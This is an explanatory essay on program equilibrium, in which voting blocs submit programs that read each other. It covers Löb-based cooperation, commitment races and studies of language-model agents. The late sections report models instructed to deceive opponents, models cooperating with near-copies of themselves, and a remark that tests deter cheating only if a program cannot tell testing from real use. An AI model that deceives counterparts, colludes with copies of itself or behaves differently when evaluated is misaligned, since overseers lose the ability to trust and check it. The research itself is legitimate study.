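Human Welfare's delegates can promise to vote for the linguine, but they can break that promise. They can also rewrite their values until they like the linguine best. If each bloc instead submits a program to cast its ballots, and every program can read the others before voting, Human Welfare can commit to the linguine while still preferring the pie.

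### Ballots that depend on the other programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) has the players submit programs that can read each other, instead of choosing moves directly. Each player can submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". If both do, both cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program meets defection. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

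The linguine deal under random ballot has the same structure, because Human Welfare gains by leaving it if the other blocs don't react. Suppose each bloc submits a program that votes for the linguine if all the other blocs submit the same program, and otherwise votes for the bloc's first choice. Kira then gets the linguine for certain, which is worth 0.80 to Human Welfare. If Human Welfare submits a program that votes for the pie, the other three programs detect this and vote for their blocs' first choices in the same ballot. Human Welfare then gets 0.64, compared with 0.88 if the other 60 ballots had stayed on the linguine. Animal Welfare and No Pork would each drop from 0.80 to 0.54 if they left the deal.

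This gives delegates a reason to keep their deals, whereas Newberry and Ord could only stipulate that they would. Unlike a threat to stop cooperating in future, it works even at the last dinner and however much is at stake, because the punishment comes in the same vote as the offence. But it works only if the parliament counts the ballots that the submitted programs produce, and no bloc can replace its program after the others have read it.

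The four blocs have different favourites, so a rule that requires identical text can't simply name one dish as "my first choice". Tennenholtz solves this by giving each player a number. The shared program lists every player's part and looks up the part for the player running it.

Programs can protect sincere ballots in the same way. Relief and Learning, the two equal blocs that use the Borda count to choose between a hospital, a school and a stadium, could both submit "rank the stadium last if the other bloc runs this rule, otherwise rank the other bloc's favourite last". Each then gets 0.75 on average, and a bloc that submits anything else gets at most 0.50. Learning only has to judge whether Relief's program will rank the stadium last, not whether Relief's ballot is sincere.

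### Programs that do not have to match

Exact matching is fragile. Two programs that rely on it will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If No Pork's programmers renamed a single variable, Kira's parliament would go back to the lottery over favourites.

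*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. The basic version cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other. Each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both can find the proof they need.

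If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone can establish this by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough.

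*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect does worse than a cautious program that cooperates only if it can prove the other will cooperate, although the first sounds more generous. Two copies of the first program defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to the statement "both programs defect". When it meets the cautious program, it cooperates and the cautious program defects.

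The proof of the second result uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The same swap turns the cautious program into the generous one and vice versa, so the two must make opposite choices when they meet. The cautious program cooperates only when it has a proof that the other will too, so it must be the one that defects.

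Programs can also run each other, but two programs that each wait for the result of running the other will never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by using chance. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. The simulated program may start its own simulation, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, and the chain ends. If ε is 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that the method works even against programs that are hard to interpret.

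They also describe a problem with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number keeps growing unless ε is at least one half. In Kira's parliament, Human Welfare, Animal Welfare and No Pork would each have to simulate the other two. With ε at one half, a Human Welfare program that always voted for the pie would still get the other two blocs' votes for the linguine half the time, and would get 0.76, nearly as much as the deal gives it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already presented simulation-based programs that finish with more than two players.

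### Almost any deal can hold

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria. Any outcome that gives every player at least their floor is an equilibrium for some set of programs. The ordinary folk theorem requires a repeated game and patient players, while this one applies to a single game with any number of players. Each program checks the others in turn, and if one differs, it takes the action that hurts that player most.

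The theorem also covers deals in which every bloc does worse than if each had voted for its favourite. For example, suppose Vertebrate Welfare values the curry at 0.5, and the four programs are written so that Human Welfare votes for the curry, Animal Welfare for the linguine, and the other two blocs for the pie. Kira then gets the pie with probability 50%, the curry with 40% and the linguine with 10%.

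| Bloc | All vote for their favourites | This deal | Most it can get by leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Animal Welfare | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| No Pork | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

No bloc gains by leaving the agreement, because the other three programs would then vote for the dish that bloc likes least. A more realistic danger is that three blocs make a deal at the expense of the fourth. If Animal Welfare ranks the linguine last because it counts deaths, the other three can agree on the linguine without it. In a repeated game, that deal holds only if Human Welfare cares enough about future dinners, but readable programs can enforce it in a single vote.

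Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result for commitments in general, the commitment folk theorem, in 2010. In a two-player game, commitments that depend on the other player's commitment can support any outcome that gives both players at least their floor. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that this dependence matters because no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If Human Welfare bound itself unconditionally to the linguine, Animal Welfare and No Pork would vote for the curry, and Human Welfare would get 0.56. Players in the commitment game can decline to commit and play the original game, so a parliament wouldn't have to force its delegates to take part.

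### Revealing values on conditions

These results assume that the participants know one another's preferences. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the commitment folk theorem to participants who have private information and can commit to conditions for revealing it.

Suppose the parliament needs unanimous consent and otherwise uses the lottery over favourites. Human Welfare values the linguine at 0.8 with a probability of 80% and at 0.5 otherwise, and only its own delegates know which. If the value is 0.5, they prefer the lottery, which they value at 0.55. No Pork makes the only proposal, either the linguine for certain or the linguine with some chance of the pie. If it proposes the linguine for certain, Human Welfare refuses when its value is 0.5, and No Pork gets 0.75 on average. If it adds a little more than a 10% chance of the pie, Human Welfare always accepts, but No Pork gets only 0.72.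 So No Pork proposes the linguine for certain, and the deal fails one time in five.

Human Welfare could avoid this by verifiably revealing to No Pork that its value is 0.5. But No Pork would then offer only a 10% chance of the pie, just enough to get Human Welfare to agree, so Human Welfare would gain almost nothing from revealing its value. Under a conditional commitment, Human Welfare's program reveals its value only to a program that will respond by offering a 20% chance of the pie. Human Welfare then gets 0.60 instead of 0.55 when its value is 0.5, and No Pork's average rises from 0.75 to 0.77.

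### Gibbard's theorem still applies

A program specifies how to act given what the others submit, so a parliament that runs readable programs is still a game form. If Kira's parliament uses plurality, no bloc can force an outcome, because the other blocs can always outvote it by submitting programs that don't depend on its program. So, by Gibbard's theorem, for some rankings at least one bloc has no program that is best regardless of what the others submit.

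*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) gives a more direct reason. For any strategy, someone can write an opponent that recognises exactly that strategy and treats it differently from all others. So no strategy can be best against every possible opponent.

Under random ballot, a sincere vote is always a bloc's best choice if delegates can't read each other's programs, but readable programs remove that guarantee. When the other three blocs run the linguine rule, Human Welfare gets 0.64 from a program that sincerely votes for the pie and 0.80 from one that also runs the rule.

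Sincere voting by everyone remains an equilibrium, however. If the other programs vote for their favourites whatever they read, no bloc can gain by submitting a different program. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs. Readable programs also add new equilibria, so delegates still have to settle on one.

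### A race to commit first

Delegates can use conditional programs to make threats as well as promises. Human Welfare could submit a program that splits its ballots evenly between the pie and the linguine if every other bloc votes only for the linguine, and casts them all for the pie otherwise. No Pork could make the same demand on behalf of the curry.

| Who makes the demand | Human Welfare gets | No Pork gets |
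|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Human Welfare only | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| No Pork only | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Each bloc prefers to give in if the other's demand is already fixed, so each has reason to fix its own demand first. A program that doesn't adapt can easily exploit one that adapts to whatever it reads. If both blocs commit to their demands, the deal collapses and both get the lottery. The parliament could make everyone submit at the same time, but a bloc that expects the others to be flexible would still be tempted to commit to a demand.

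Readable programs also give a manipulator the information it needs. If Learning's program always submits a sincere ranking, Relief can read it and know for certain that burying the school will make the hospital win.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing an opponent's program helps in competitive games. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents across four games, in 540 tournaments. All five won more often when they had an imperfect reconstruction of the opponent's program than when they knew only the rules, and more often still when they had its actual code. Weaker models gained the most. The opponents could not react to being exploited, so the result applies to delegates that always vote the same way, not to conditional programs that can read the manipulator's code and change their own votes.

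### What language models do with readable programs

Formal proofs about large, arbitrary programs are impractical, so recent work uses language models to read the programs instead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these models "approximate interpreters" because they respond to what a program appears to do rather than to what they can prove about it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such code. They collected 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every other name in the code was also scrambled.

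That would not be reliable enough for the linguine deal, because Human Welfare, Animal Welfare and No Pork would each have to read three other programs. If each reading independently had a 12% chance of error, all nine would be right only about a third of the time. Current models are stronger, though, and a short voting rule should be easier to read than many of those programs, some of which acted at random.

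Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent wrote a new program after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the two programs played ten rounds. They instructed the agents either to maximise their payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. Each pairing ran ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour.

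The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Every type scored highest against the agents that avoided deception, which were only moderately exploited. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, as agents learned from earlier games. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which would have supported it even without readable code.

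The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable.

Glass tested strategies written in plain language. In each game, one player either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played all nine, including itself, in both roles. "Share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy" scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1 and never sharing 40.4. Two other models agreed with Claude on 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 decisions.

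When the winning strategy met a copy of itself, its text allowed either mutual sharing or mutual refusal. The model chose sharing, but nothing in the strategy required that. A parliament that relied on models to interpret its programs would depend on how those models resolve such ambiguities.

Two of the other strategies punished each other. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other refused to share with anyone who would exploit the unconditionally generous. Glass simulated 2,000 populations with different starting mixtures. The first survived in about 80% of them and the second in about 20%, and the outcome depended mainly on which was more common at the start. Delegates could likewise get stuck disagreeing about which deals to enforce.

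Language models sometimes cooperate without seeing each other's code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) told nine models only how similar they were to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%. A model can reason that a near copy will probably make the same choice it does, but this reasoning is weak support for a deal between blocs. Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and cooperation was much harder in games with more than two players.

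### When the code hides the decision

A delegate built on a language model could give the parliament a readable program that only asks the model how to vote, so the others would learn almost nothing from reading it. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game without readable programs.

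They also ran simulations with eight hand-written programs for the prisoner's dilemma, each of which cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other was a program it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence, no equilibrium was fully cooperative if their information removed 47% or less of the uncertainty about the other program. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify each other exactly.

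A parliament could therefore have each delegate write a short voting rule in advance and count only the ballots that rule produces. The rule would have to state the conditions for each vote openly, which is easy for a single vote on dinner and much harder for a month of motions not yet drafted. A parliament could also learn about delegates by testing how they vote, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from real use.
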